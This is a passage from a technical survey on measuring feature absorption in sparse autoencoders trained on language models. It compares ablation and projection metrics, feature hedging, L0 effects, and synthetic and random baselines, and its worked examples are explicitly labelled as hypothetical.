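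Adding a level to the spelling task gives another hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a letter as the parent and a two-letter prefix with at least 20 training tokens as the child, so that "st" implies "s". It reports absorption on 35% of one letter's tokens. It also measures absorption from labels and activations alone, and across TopK SAEs this measure had a correlation of 0.975 with one that uses a probe. If this result held for other hierarchies, it would remove one of the requirements above, but the evidence comes from letters, where good probes are easy to train.

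### How ambiguity and context affect entity labels

Unlike a word's first letter, an entity label can depend on the sentence. "Nice" isn't always a French city, and words for animals ("turkey"), colours ("orange") and months ("March") can have other meanings too. The model represents what a word means in context, so a label taken from a word list can be wrong.

Some of these errors are harmless. Suppose "march" in "they march north" is labeled "month". If the probe doesn't classify it as a month, the token is excluded from the score. But if the training data contain many such errors, the probe may learn to classify "march" as a month in any sense. The month latent is then correctly inactive on a token where the test requires it to fire, and whichever latent fires instead can look like an absorbing latent. Dalili and Mahdavi kept "May" and "March" only in date contexts when they selected units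 for steering the model, but they don't mention such a filter when they describe the absorption test.

Cities that share a name cause a similar error. Peng and colleagues labelled each of 69,182 city records with its country. Valencia in Spain and Valencia in Venezuela would produce the same text with different labels, so no latent could match both labels.

Context can also determine whether the model represents the parent. Peng and colleagues gave embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, questions of the form "what continent is [city] in". Without the question, SAEs of every width failed to detect the continent reliably. If a continent latent does not fire on a bare city name, the reason may therefore be that the model does not represent the continent there. In a model that reads from left to right, the question or some solved examples must come before the name.

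Having several parents also complicates the probe. If all the negative examples are ordinary words, a probe for French cities can succeed by detecting place names, so the negatives should include cities in other countries.

### A worked example with French cities

Suppose researchers want to know whether latents for individual towns absorb "is in France". All the numbers below are invented.

They take 400 French towns from a place-name database and drop 60, including Nice and Tours, whose names are ordinary words or also belong to towns abroad. Their prompt contains solved examples such as "Osaka is in the country: Japan" and ends with "Lyon is in the country:". They keep the 240 of the remaining 340 towns for which the model outputs "France". Because many names span several tokens, they read the activations at the last token of each name, when the model has processed all of it.

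They train the probe on 120 of these towns, with foreign cities as negatives, and it correctly identifies 100 of the other 120. One latent stands out as the "France" latent, and adding a second raises F1 by less than 0.03. On the 100 towns, this main latent does the following:

- on 60, it accounts for the whole projection onto the probe direction
- on 20, it fires weakly, supplying 70% of the projection while other latents supply 30%
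- on 20, it is off

Under the ablation metric, 8 of the 20 silent towns have one latent that passes both conditions, so the rate is 8/100, or 8%. Entities need a further check because a model may compute the country from the town's identity at a later layer. Ablating the Lyon latent would then ruin the answer even if that latent had no "France" component. The researchers therefore repeat the step that Chanin and colleagues used for "short" and ablate only the part of the latent outside the probe direction. The answer still collapses on 3 of the 8 towns. The other 5 give a rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%.

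Under the projection metric, each of the 20 weak towns scores 0.3. Each of the silent towns scores 1, provided that other latents contribute anything at all. With *SAEBench*'s published settings, the mean is

(20 × 0.3 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 0.26

Dalili and Mahdavi use stricter settings. They count at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 to the probe, and together these must supply at least 40% of the projection. The 20 weak towns score 0 under these settings, because other latents supply only 30% of the projection. If 9 of the silent towns meet the criteria, the mean score is 9/100.

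| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation | 8% |
| Ablation, after the extra check | 5% |
| Projection, *SAEBench* settings | 26% |
| Projection, Dalili and Mahdavi's settings | 9% |

The measured absorption rate also depends on the word list. An SAE is unlikely to have a latent for a small town that its training text rarely mentioned, and without one, no town latent can absorb "France". If all 5 confirmed cases were among the 20 best-known towns, the rate would be 25% for those towns and zero for the other 80. Adding more villages to the list would lower the overall rate without any change to the SAE. Reporting separate rates for common and rare names avoids this distortion.

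### Concept families on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi built their benchmark to test SASA, a new kind of SAE in which each unit has several decoder directions instead of one. They argue that some concepts need more than one direction. The months, for example, form a ring in activation space, and an ordinary SAE tends to cover such a ring with many latents. Their main SASA has 4,096 units with six directions each (24,576 in total), and each unit switches on or off as a whole. They trained it on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, alongside TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same number of directions and the same 300 million tokens of text.

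The ten families are weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals, with 4 to 16 members each. Dalili and Mahdavi collected natural occurrences of the words from The Pile instead of writing prompts. For each family, they trained a linear probe to distinguish members from background tokens, using half of each member's examples for training and half for testing. They selected the main units with sparse probes and the usual 0.03 rule, where a unit is one latent in an ordinary SAE or one whole group in SASA.

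Mean absorption is the projection score with the stricter settings described above. A token counts towards full absorption when all the main units are off and one other unit, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025, supplies at least 40% of the projection. Because the two measures use different cosine limits, a token can count towards full absorption and still add nothing to mean absorption.

They say they kept the absorption thresholds and the 0.03 rule for families, but they do not say whether they also required a probe F1 above 0.6, as they did for letters. The average may therefore include families with weak probes.

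The table gives their results at an L0 of 120, as percentages over three training runs. The CE score measures how well the language model predicts text using the SAE's reconstruction of its activations. A score of 100% matches the original model, and 0% matches the model with those activations set to zero.

| SAE | Letters, mean | Letters, full | Families, mean | Families, full | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
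| TopK | 21.7 ± 3.0 | 22.8 ± 2.1 | 52.7 ± 18.0 | 25.0 ± 14.4 | 99.6 |
| BatchTopK | 25.3 ± 2.3 | 21.4 ± 2.1 | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 29.6 ± 8.7 | 99.7 |
| Matryoshka | 37.5 ± 3.5 | 35.0 ± 5.0 | 46.4 ± 3.6 | 25.2 ± 3.1 | 99.6 |
| SASA | 11.3 ± 0.9 | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 23.9 ± 4.4 | 10.9 ± 4.0 | 98.7 |

SASA had about half as much family absorption as the best ordinary SAE. The ranking of the three ordinary SAEs changed with the hierarchy. Matryoshka had the most absorption on letters but the lowest mean on families, although TopK's results varied so much between runs that TopK's place is uncertain.

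Some of the letter results are also hard to reconcile with *SAEBench*, which found the least absorption in Matryoshka SAEs and less absorption at higher L0. Here, Matryoshka's mean letter absorption rose from 17.9% at an L0 of 60 to 52.1% at 240, and its family absorption rose from 32.0% to 59.4%. The language model, layer and scoring thresholds all differ from those used for *SAEBench*'s Gemma results, and any of them could explain the discrepancy.

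#### How much of the gain comes from subspaces

Dalili and Mahdavi scored SASA by individual direction on letters but by whole group on families. They scored whole groups because the choice of coordinates inside a group is arbitrary and shouldn't affect the score. This is sensible, but it lets one SASA unit respond to several kinds of member, while an ordinary latent has a single direction. Reducing the group size from six to two raised mean family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to Matryoshka's 46.4%, but raised mean letter absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

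SASA reconstructs less well than the others. Its CE score of 98.7% is 1.3 points short of perfect, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 points for the others. One way to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile is to compare SAEs with similar CE scores instead of the same L0. The appendix has the results needed to do this for smaller SAEs, with 12,288 directions.

| SAE | L0 | CE score | Mean family absorption |
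|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5 | 25.5 ± 5.0 |
| Matryoshka | 30 | 98.7 | 26.5 ± 13.0 |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3 | 36.6 ± 8.3 |
| Matryoshka | 60 | 99.2 | 45.9 ± 8.3 |
| BatchTopK | 60 | 99.3 | 48.1 ± 6.0 |

The first pair is practically a tie. SASA still does better at a CE score of about 99.3%, but by 9 to 12 points, and runs vary by 6 to 8 points. Its advantage is therefore clearest at a fixed L0, and someone who cares mostly about reconstruction has less reason to switch.

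SASA does provide information about which member of a family is present, and an absorption score leaves that out. A classifier given six directions from SASA identified the member with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for BatchTopK.

#### The problem with small families

The 0.03 rule can mistake an absorbing latent for a main latent when a letter is as rare as X, and small families make this mistake more likely. Suppose a family has *n* equally common members and the main latent fires on all but one, with no false alarms. Its recall is (n − 1)/n. Adding the latent for the missing member raises recall to 1, and F1 rises by

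1 − 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1) = 1/(2n − 1)

The rise is 1/13 (0.077) for the seven weekdays and 1/31 (0.032) for a family of 16, the largest in the benchmark. Both exceed 0.03, so the score would miss the absorption. But the ordinary SAEs scored around 50%, which suggests their latents don't divide families this neatly.

The test can also err in the other direction. Every member appears in both halves of the probe's data, so a probe that has learned the members separately, as in the weekday example earlier, could still pass. Training the probe on some members and testing it on others would show whether the family has a shared direction. The 0.03 rule could also require each added main latent to fire on several different members. Both changes are harder with four seasons than with sixteen animals, and some families may be too small for this kind of test.

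### Dvořák's comparison of the two metrics

Dvořák wanted to know whether the ablation and projection metrics still agree on hierarchies other than first letters. He replicated the first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B and found a mean absorption rate of 0.032, with absorption falling steeply as L0 rose. The curve had the same shape as *SAEBench*'s but was about a third as high. He attributes the lower rates to the better training of Google's SAEs. Last letters gave a similar curve, with somewhat higher rates at medium and high L0, so absorption isn't limited to first letters.

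He then tried properties that don't concern a particular letter and that he could label from the tokenizer: capitalised words, words entirely in capitals, and common suffixes. Only capitalisation had hundreds of candidate tokens. The others had 9 to 33, and he treats those results as anecdotal.

On capitalisation, the projection metric found a single dominant latent other than the main one on 12% of 130 tokens (95% interval 7.7% to 19.1%). Replacing the probe direction with a random one, to measure how often this happens by chance, gave 3% (95% interval 1.4% to 8.1%). The two intervals just overlap. On spelling, the same metric gave 53%.

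The ablation metric found no absorption at all: 0 of 727 candidate tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 0 of 273 on the larger Gemma-2-9B.

A zero like this could mean that the test wasn't working, so Dvořák checked two possible causes. The first was that the model couldn't do the task, but Gemma-2-9B judged capitalisation correctly 91% of the time. When he lowered the model's first-letter accuracy to about the same level, the ablation metric still found absorption in 1.7% to 3.5% of spelling cases. If capitalisation had the lowest of those rates, one would expect four or five cases among 273 tokens, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. The second possible cause was the layer, but the ablation rate for spelling was 4.5% at the same layer and L0 of Gemma-2-9B, so the metric does work there.

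The disagreement therefore seems real, though it has more than one explanation. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents because the concept is common and correlates with many others. The ablation metric would then be zero even if the main latent often failed to fire, since no single latent would stand out. A zero rules out a single substitute latent that the model depends on, but it doesn't show that the capitalisation latent is a reliable detector.

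His conclusion that the standard metric over-reports absorption also needs care. He calls his projection metric the current *SAEBench* standard, but it tests for one dominant latent, whereas *SAEBench*'s mean fraction adds up the contributions of many. His version is closer to the full absorption rate as Dalili and Mahdavi define it. The mean fraction's behaviour on capitalisation is still unknown, and it might well be higher because it would include more small contributions.

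Dvořák self-published the audit and acknowledges its limits. Its results rest on one property with enough tokens, one family of models and one type of SAE, and the gap between 12% and 3% is about a dozen tokens. He has put the code and a 15-page technical report on GitHub and says he is extending the work to a second type of SAE and a second property. No follow-up seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

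### Larger taxonomies

Some bigger hierarchies already have labels. ImageNet arranges photographs in a hierarchy of categories, and WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, does the same for nouns. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies SAEs to hierarchy in vision models, but there seems to be no published absorption score for image classes or for WordNet's noun categories.

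For text, Peng and colleagues come closest to measuring absorption in other hierarchies, but they measured how well a single latent recovers a category. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on half of the data and reported the F1 on the other half. They tested word prefixes, cities grouped by country and continent, and species grouped at six levels from kingdom to genus. Average F1 was highest at a width of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. A low F1 can have many causes, so these averages don't measure absorption, though one of the prefix results comes very close to doing so.

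In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all words starting with "a". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the best "a" latent missed most words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as", and separate latents fired on those. The table gives the share of words on which each latent fired.

| SAE width | Latent | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
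| 2,048 | "a" | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 2,048 | The latent for that prefix | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Peng and colleagues estimated what each latent writes by comparing it with the latents of their largest SAE. The "ab" latent wrote about 0.85 of the "ab" direction and 0.36 of the "a" direction, as expected if it had absorbed part of the parent.

At still larger widths, the "a" latent recovered, whereas *SAEBench* found more absorption in wider SAEs. But Peng and colleagues also allowed more active latents as width grew, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip disappeared, so having too few active latents seems to explain the missing "a" words better than width alone.

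Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a large enough SAE with a suitable L0 will recover parents and children together, whereas Chanin and colleagues concluded that tuning width and sparsity can't fully remove absorption. They disagree partly because they make different assumptions about feature strength. In the two-feature algebra, both features have strength 1, and absorption lowers the parent latent's activation by δ times the child's strength. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be stronger than the parent. If the parent has strength 0.2, the child has strength 1 and δ is 0.7, the parent latent would have to fire at 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. It can't fire below 0, so it stays off, and the child latent adds 0.7 of the parent direction when the correct amount is 0.2. Absorption then makes the reconstruction worse, so the reconstruction loss penalizes it. If "France" is often weak in the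 activations when "Lyon" is strong, cities may show less absorption than letters do. Researchers could check this by comparing how much country and first-letter features vary along their probe directions.

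## Ruling out other explanations of a high or low score

Every absorption test begins with a case where the probe detects the parent feature but the main latent is inactive or weak. Several faults besides absorption can cause this, and fixing one can make another worse. The table lists the usual signs of each fault and a control that helps distinguish it from absorption.

| Explanation | Main latent's encoder | Decoder directions | What fires | Control |
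|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Contains a negative amount of the child | Child's latent includes the parent, main latent's is clean | Child's latent, while the main latent is weak or off | Ablate the child's latent with and without its parent component |
| Undetected split | Responds to part of the parent, such as lower-case words | Both latents point along the probe | A second latent, on many unrelated words | Recount the main latents with a lower F1 threshold |
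| Feature hedging | Contains part of a correlated feature | Contain the same part | Main latent, too strongly or too weakly | Add latents and continue training |
| L0 too low | Contains parts of correlated features | Contain the same parts, in most latents | Too few latents | Retrain at several L0 values |
| Probe reads word identity | No fixed pattern | Word latents overlap with the probe | Word latents | Keep all variants of a word on one side of the data split |
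| Several dimensions | Responds to one part of the range | Related latents share a small subspace | Neighbouring latents take turns | Look for a ring or curve in the members' average activations |

### A misleading probe or a feature with several dimensions

A probe can still rely on word identity even if it is tested on held-out tokens. The tokens "short" and " short" are different, so a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Their activations probably share a direction for the word itself, and a probe that has learned this direction can classify the held-out token correctly. The latent for "short" then overlaps with the probe because both represent the word, and the projection test can give a false positive for absorption.

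If variants of a word appear in both the training and test data, a letter probe can score well by recognising the word. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all variants of a word in the same half of the data. To estimate how much it matters, they can assign each word to one of 26 groups at random and train probes for these groups. If those probes beat chance when the data is split by token but not when it is split by word, some of the letter probes' accuracy may also come from recognising words.

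A feature with several dimensions, such as the ring of months, produces a different problem, because no single latent can represent it. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent at a time for the months. To keep the error within 10% of the ring's radius at every point, it needs 32 evenly spaced latents, and for 5% it needs 63. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. For a feature with *d* dimensions and at most *k* active latents, where *k* is less than *d*, the number of decoder directions must be at least

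C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here *t* is the feature's strength, ε is the permitted error and C is a constant. The paper also shows that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a smaller set could reconstruct the feature perfectly, but this second result doesn't cover TopK SAEs.

Researchers selected 77 SAE latents in Mistral-7B that responded to month names. The 12 most important supplied only 28% of the total activation of these latents. A latent for some of the months would therefore miss the others even without absorption. Moving an activation around the ring of month representations changed the model's calendar predictions, so the model seems to use the ring.

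To distinguish a ring from absorption, researchers can average the activations for each member and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. A ring varies mostly in two dimensions. Under absorption, the members share the parent direction, and their remaining differences would usually span more than two dimensions.

### How feature hedging works

Absorption requires the SAE to have a latent for the child. If the SAE is too narrow to have one, the parent's latent may mix in part of the child's direction, a fault that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. The reconstruction loss causes hedging, whereas the pressure for sparsity causes absorption.

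The simplest case has a single latent and two features at right angles, a parent f₁ and a child f₂. The latent uses one direction of length 1 for both its encoder and its decoder:

u = cos θ · f₁ + sin θ · f₂

At θ = 0 it represents only the parent. Its squared error is sin²θ when the parent occurs alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both features occur. If these cases make up 30% and 10% of the inputs, and neither feature occurs in the rest, the average error is

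0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The correct latent has an error of 0.10. The error is lowest, about 0.07, at an angle of 17°, where the latent contains 0.30 times as much of the child as of the parent. An L1 penalty hardly changes this because the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

The team trained single-latent SAEs on several versions of this problem. Feature f₁ was present in 25% of inputs each time.

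| Relation | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is present | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is absent | Amount of f₂ in the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.20 | None | Not needed |
| f₂ is a child of f₁ | 0.20 | 0 | Positive | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.20 | 0.10 | Positive | Yes |
| Negative correlation | 0.10 | 0.20 | Negative | No |

In the parent-child case, the latent's cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its similarity with the parent. The formula above gives 0.24 for those probabilities. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features correctly in the two correlated cases, but in the parent-child case a second latent would lead to absorption.

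The first check for hedging is the direction of the error. Positive hedging makes the parent's latent fire more when the child is also present. For example, the latent with an angle of 17° fires at 0.96 on the parent alone and at 1.25 on the parent and child together. Absorption makes the parent's latent fire less on the child, so positive hedging can't explain why the latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short".

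Negative hedging can look like absorption. If the "starts with S" latent contains a negative amount of some other feature, it will fire less on S-words that have that feature, so its encoder resembles that of an absorbed latent. But its decoder contains the same negative component, whereas absorption doesn't add one to the parent's decoder. The other feature also has no latent of its own to supply the missing "starts with S" direction, so more of that direction ends up in the error term.

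### Measuring hedging in language models

The team measured hedging by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, training it on another 250 million tokens, and training a copy without the new latents on the same text. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder should lose some of that feature. To calculate the hedging degree, the team took the difference between the old latents' decoders in the two SAEs, projected it onto the new latents, and subtracted its projection onto 64 random directions. The team used decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder unchanged.

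Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially at widths of about 4,000 or less, but even SAEs with 65,536 latents had some. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had less effect, although BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging at very low L0. These results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

One example from that layer looks like the toy problem. The team added a single latent to an SAE of width 8,192, and the new latent learned to track CSS files, which style web pages. The existing latent that lost most of this direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link such files. Before CSS had its own latent, the "rel" latent had apparently included part of the CSS feature.

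A narrower SAE can have a lower absorption score because more of its features are hedged. Measuring the hedging degree would detect this, but it requires extra training for every SAE. Comparing the main latent's encoder and decoder takes less compute and can serve as a first check.

### Why a cure for absorption can increase hedging

Each inner group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE acts as a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, the team varied the weight β on the loss of an inner group containing only the parent's latent. When the latent was trained on that loss alone, hedging added positive amounts of the child features to its encoder. When β was 0, the SAE was an ordinary one, and absorption added negative amounts. At β = 0.25 the two effects nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost correct.

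This balance depended on the children being equally common. When the team changed the children's probabilities to 0.02, 0.20 and 0.50, the best single weight was about 0.17. At that weight, the latent still had slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

The team also trained SAEs with five nested levels on Gemma-2-2B, using ten random seeds for each setting. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level had a fixed fraction of the weight of the level outside it. With a fraction of about 0.75, the SAEs scored better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a disentanglement metric from *SAEBench*. Their absorption score stayed good. The TPP result is weak evidence, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* later found that TPP scores often got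 worse as SAEs trained for longer.

A Matryoshka SAE with little absorption may still have a poor parent latent. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, similarly objects that Matryoshka training relies on the false assumption that a narrow SAE will represent the parent correctly. Anyone using such an SAE to edit a model should check the parent latent's decoder as well as its absorption score, since editing with a hedged decoder also changes other features.

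### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can be wide enough and still mix features if it can't activate enough latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on data with five features, of which two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each mixed in some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents mixed in a negative amount of the first feature.

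Researchers could easily mistake the positive case for absorption. Four latents write part of another feature, as absorbing latents do, but none of the four features they represent implies it. If researchers treated the shared feature as a parent, a projection test could count those contributions as absorption.

In a larger example with 50 features, an average of 11 were active. An SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. Better reconstruction was therefore a sign of worse latents in this example. An L0 of 5 affected every latent, while an L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many latents correct.

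The starting value of L0 also mattered. The SAE recovered the correct features when L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, but many latents stayed wrong when L0 started at 2 and rose to 11. A researcher who suspects that L0 is too low should therefore train a new SAE from scratch, or start with a high L0 and lower it.

The correct L0 for a language model is unknown, so the pair propose measuring the average pairwise absolute cosine similarity of the decoder directions instead. Mixing makes latents more similar, so this average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the toy model. For SAEs of width 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 dropped below about 200. Sparse probing also worked best near that point. Because the minimum can be very broad, the pair recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

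Many of the absorption comparisons in the previous sections used SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 120, so their latents may also have been mixing features because L0 was too low. Measured absorption does fall at higher L0, but part of that fall could come from reduced mixing. Comparing architectures at the same L0 is still fair, but the best-scoring architecture's latents may not be correct.

TopK SAEs allow a further check without retraining. A main latent might be off only because it ranked just below the *k* strongest latents. Researchers can compare its value before the cutoff with its value on other S-words. A normal value suggests that *k* is too small, while an unusually low or negative one is consistent with absorption or negative hedging.

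### Low scores from poor latents

A low score can also come from a latent that represents the letter badly. In a hypothetical example, a dataset contains 1,000 S-words and many other words, and the probe identifies every S-word correctly.

- In the first SAE, the S latent fires on 900 S-words and 20 others. Of the 100 S-words it misses, 60 pass the ablation test.
- In the second SAE, the best latent is very dense. It fires on all 1,000 S-words and on 4,000 others.
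- In the third SAE, the best latent fires on only 200 S-words. On each of the other 800, two word latents share the first letter equally, and each of these latents covers only a few words.

When the main latent fires on an S-word, assume that it supplies the whole projection.

| SAE | Precision | Recall | F1 | Absorption by ablation | *SAEBench* mean fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good S latent | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
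| Very dense latent | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| No proper S latent | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.80 |

The SAE with the best S latent has the worst ablation score. Neither metric detects the dense latent. The third SAE has a perfect ablation score because neither word latent has a clearly larger ablation effect than the other, but the projection metric gives it a very high score.

Reporting precision and recall alongside the absorption score reveals both failures. Requiring a minimum F1 for the main latent would also exclude them, and the 0.4 used by *Tree SAE* is enough here. The results should list letters below the minimum as having no usable latent. If these letters were dropped without comment, an SAE would look better the more letters it failed to represent.

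### Tests on data with known features

On synthetic data, researchers know every feature and can check directly whether a parent latent fires when it should. The largest standard synthetic set is Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees of parents and children. About 34 features are active at a time. Some features are correlated, and some are much more common than others.

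They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, although their reconstruction was poor. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained on the same data. Matryoshka SAEs also led in a version with deeper trees. This agrees with their low absorption scores on real models, but the paper gives no absorption score for its synthetic SAEs, so the agreement is only indirect.

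*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* came closer to a direct test by comparing other *SAEBench* metrics with true recovery on 35 synthetic SAEs. Sparse probing scores tracked true recovery fairly well, with rank correlations of up to 0.87. TPP scores had almost no correlation with it at the metric's standard setting. On spurious correlation removal, another disentanglement metric, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for absorption.

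Testing a perfect SAE would be a good first step, because its mean absorption fraction might not be zero. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Suppose all 34 active features are equally strong and the probe points exactly along the parent. The other 33 latents then contribute small positive and negative amounts, and *SAEBench*'s rule counts only the positive ones. A rough calculation gives a mean absorption fraction of about 0.18 with no absorption. A trained probe would probably avoid some of this overlap, so the figure could be lower. The ablation score would be 0 because the parent latent activates whenever its feature is present.

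*HiPACE* (2026) tested whether theory can predict when absorption occurs. It varied the sparsity, the depth of the hierarchy and the correlation between siblings across 507 synthetic settings. Its bound predicted where absorption would appear in all four extreme regimes tested. In trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 results were within 1 of the prediction, but the largest families deviated by 3. These results support the theory in simple hierarchies but don't validate the first-letter scores.

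The choice of synthetic data can also reverse a ranking. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment with equally common features in which TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 0.03%. The survey warns against comparing such percentages across generators, because the architectures and the rules for matching latents to features differ too. A synthetic test of absorption scores would therefore need several kinds of data to support a general claim.

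### Variation between training runs

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can change its dictionary considerably. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features reappeared across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

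The latents that change between seeds may matter less for reconstruction than for absorption. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. A latent for a single word such as "short" could easily be unstable. If so, a different seed would change which words show absorption, even if the average rate stayed similar. Researchers could test this by comparing the lists of absorbed words between runs.

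For the average rate, the best available estimate comes from the five BatchTopK runs by Jin and colleagues, which had a standard deviation of 0.024. The benchmark audit gives a formula for the smallest reliable difference between two single runs when the standard deviation *s* comes from five:

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For BatchTopK, this figure, which covers differences between training runs, is about 0.09. A fall in absorption from 0.19 to 0.15 is therefore weak evidence if a paper trains each design only once. The test itself also has random parts, such as the solved examples in the prompt and the split between training and test words. Running the test several times on one SAE would measure that noise separately.

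### Random baselines

Random baselines show how high a score can be when an SAE or a language model has learned nothing useful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many settings, the reconstruction and automatic explanation scores were similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with random features, and according to the benchmark audit, these matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automatic explanation and causal editing.

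*SAEBench* also compared SAEs from a trained model with SAEs from a randomly initialised one, using five metrics that did not include absorption. SAEs from the trained model did better on most of them, especially sparse probing, but SAEs from the random model had higher TPP scores. *SAEBench* cautions that the TPP scores are hard to compare because probes on random models start from lower accuracy.

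The same problem would affect absorption. A model with random weights has not learned to represent first letters, so its probes should fail on held-out words, leaving no absorption to score. If the probes succeed, the split between training and test data probably has a leak.

A more useful baseline keeps the trained model and shuffles the SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Every latent still fires on the same words, so the main latents' F1 scores don't change, but each latent's decoder direction no longer corresponds to the words it fires on. The ablation test should then find almost no absorption. *SAEBench*'s fraction could still be high, because the main latents would contribute little along the probe direction and small positive contributions from other latents would dominate the ratio. The random probe direction in Dvořák's capitalisation audit is a similar baseline that shows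 how often a dominant latent appears by chance.

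## Looking for absorption inside the dictionary when no hierarchy is given

All the tests so far need a labelled parent feature, but a model may have many parent features that nobody has thought to look for. The alternative is to search the SAE for pairs of latents where one seems to have absorbed the other's feature.

### Why reconstruction cannot reveal absorption

In the two-feature example, where f₁ is the parent and f₂ the child, the SAE reconstructs both possible inputs, f₁ and f₁ + f₂, perfectly for every δ from 0 to 1. Held-out data doesn't help detect absorption, because it contains the same two kinds of input. Choosing the SAE with the lower training loss would be worse, because an L1 penalty favours the one with absorption.

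The two SAEs do differ on an input that contains only the child. Given f₂, the clean SAE outputs f₂, while an SAE with δ = 0.7 outputs f₂ + 0.7f₁. But the child never occurs alone, and a researcher who wanted to build this input would already have to know f₂. The obvious substitute is the child latent's own decoder direction, f₂ + 0.7f₁, but that doesn't work either:

parent latent: (f₁ − 0.7f₂) · (f₂ + 0.7f₁) = 0.7 − 0.7 = 0

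child latent: f₂ · (f₂ + 0.7f₁) = 1

The child latent fires at 1 and writes f₂ + 0.7f₁, so the reconstruction is perfect again. Evidence of absorption therefore has to come from something other than reconstruction error, such as the weights, the tokens on which latents fire, the model's behaviour or a second SAE. The table shows how the weights and activations change with δ.

| δ | Cosine of each encoder with its own decoder | Cosine between the two decoders | Parent latent when both features are present | Reconstruction error |
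|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

The first cosine is 1/√(1 + δ²) and the second is δ/√(1 + δ²).

### Encoders that differ from their decoders

Chanin and colleagues suggested that this mismatch between encoder and decoder might help detect absorption, but warned that it could have other causes. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to their toy-model post, argues that absorption requires the mismatch. A tied SAE, in which each latent reads and writes the same direction, had no absorption in the simple toy case. This makes sense, because a parent latent that read f₁ − f₂ would also have to write f₁ − f₂, which would subtract "short" from every other S-word.

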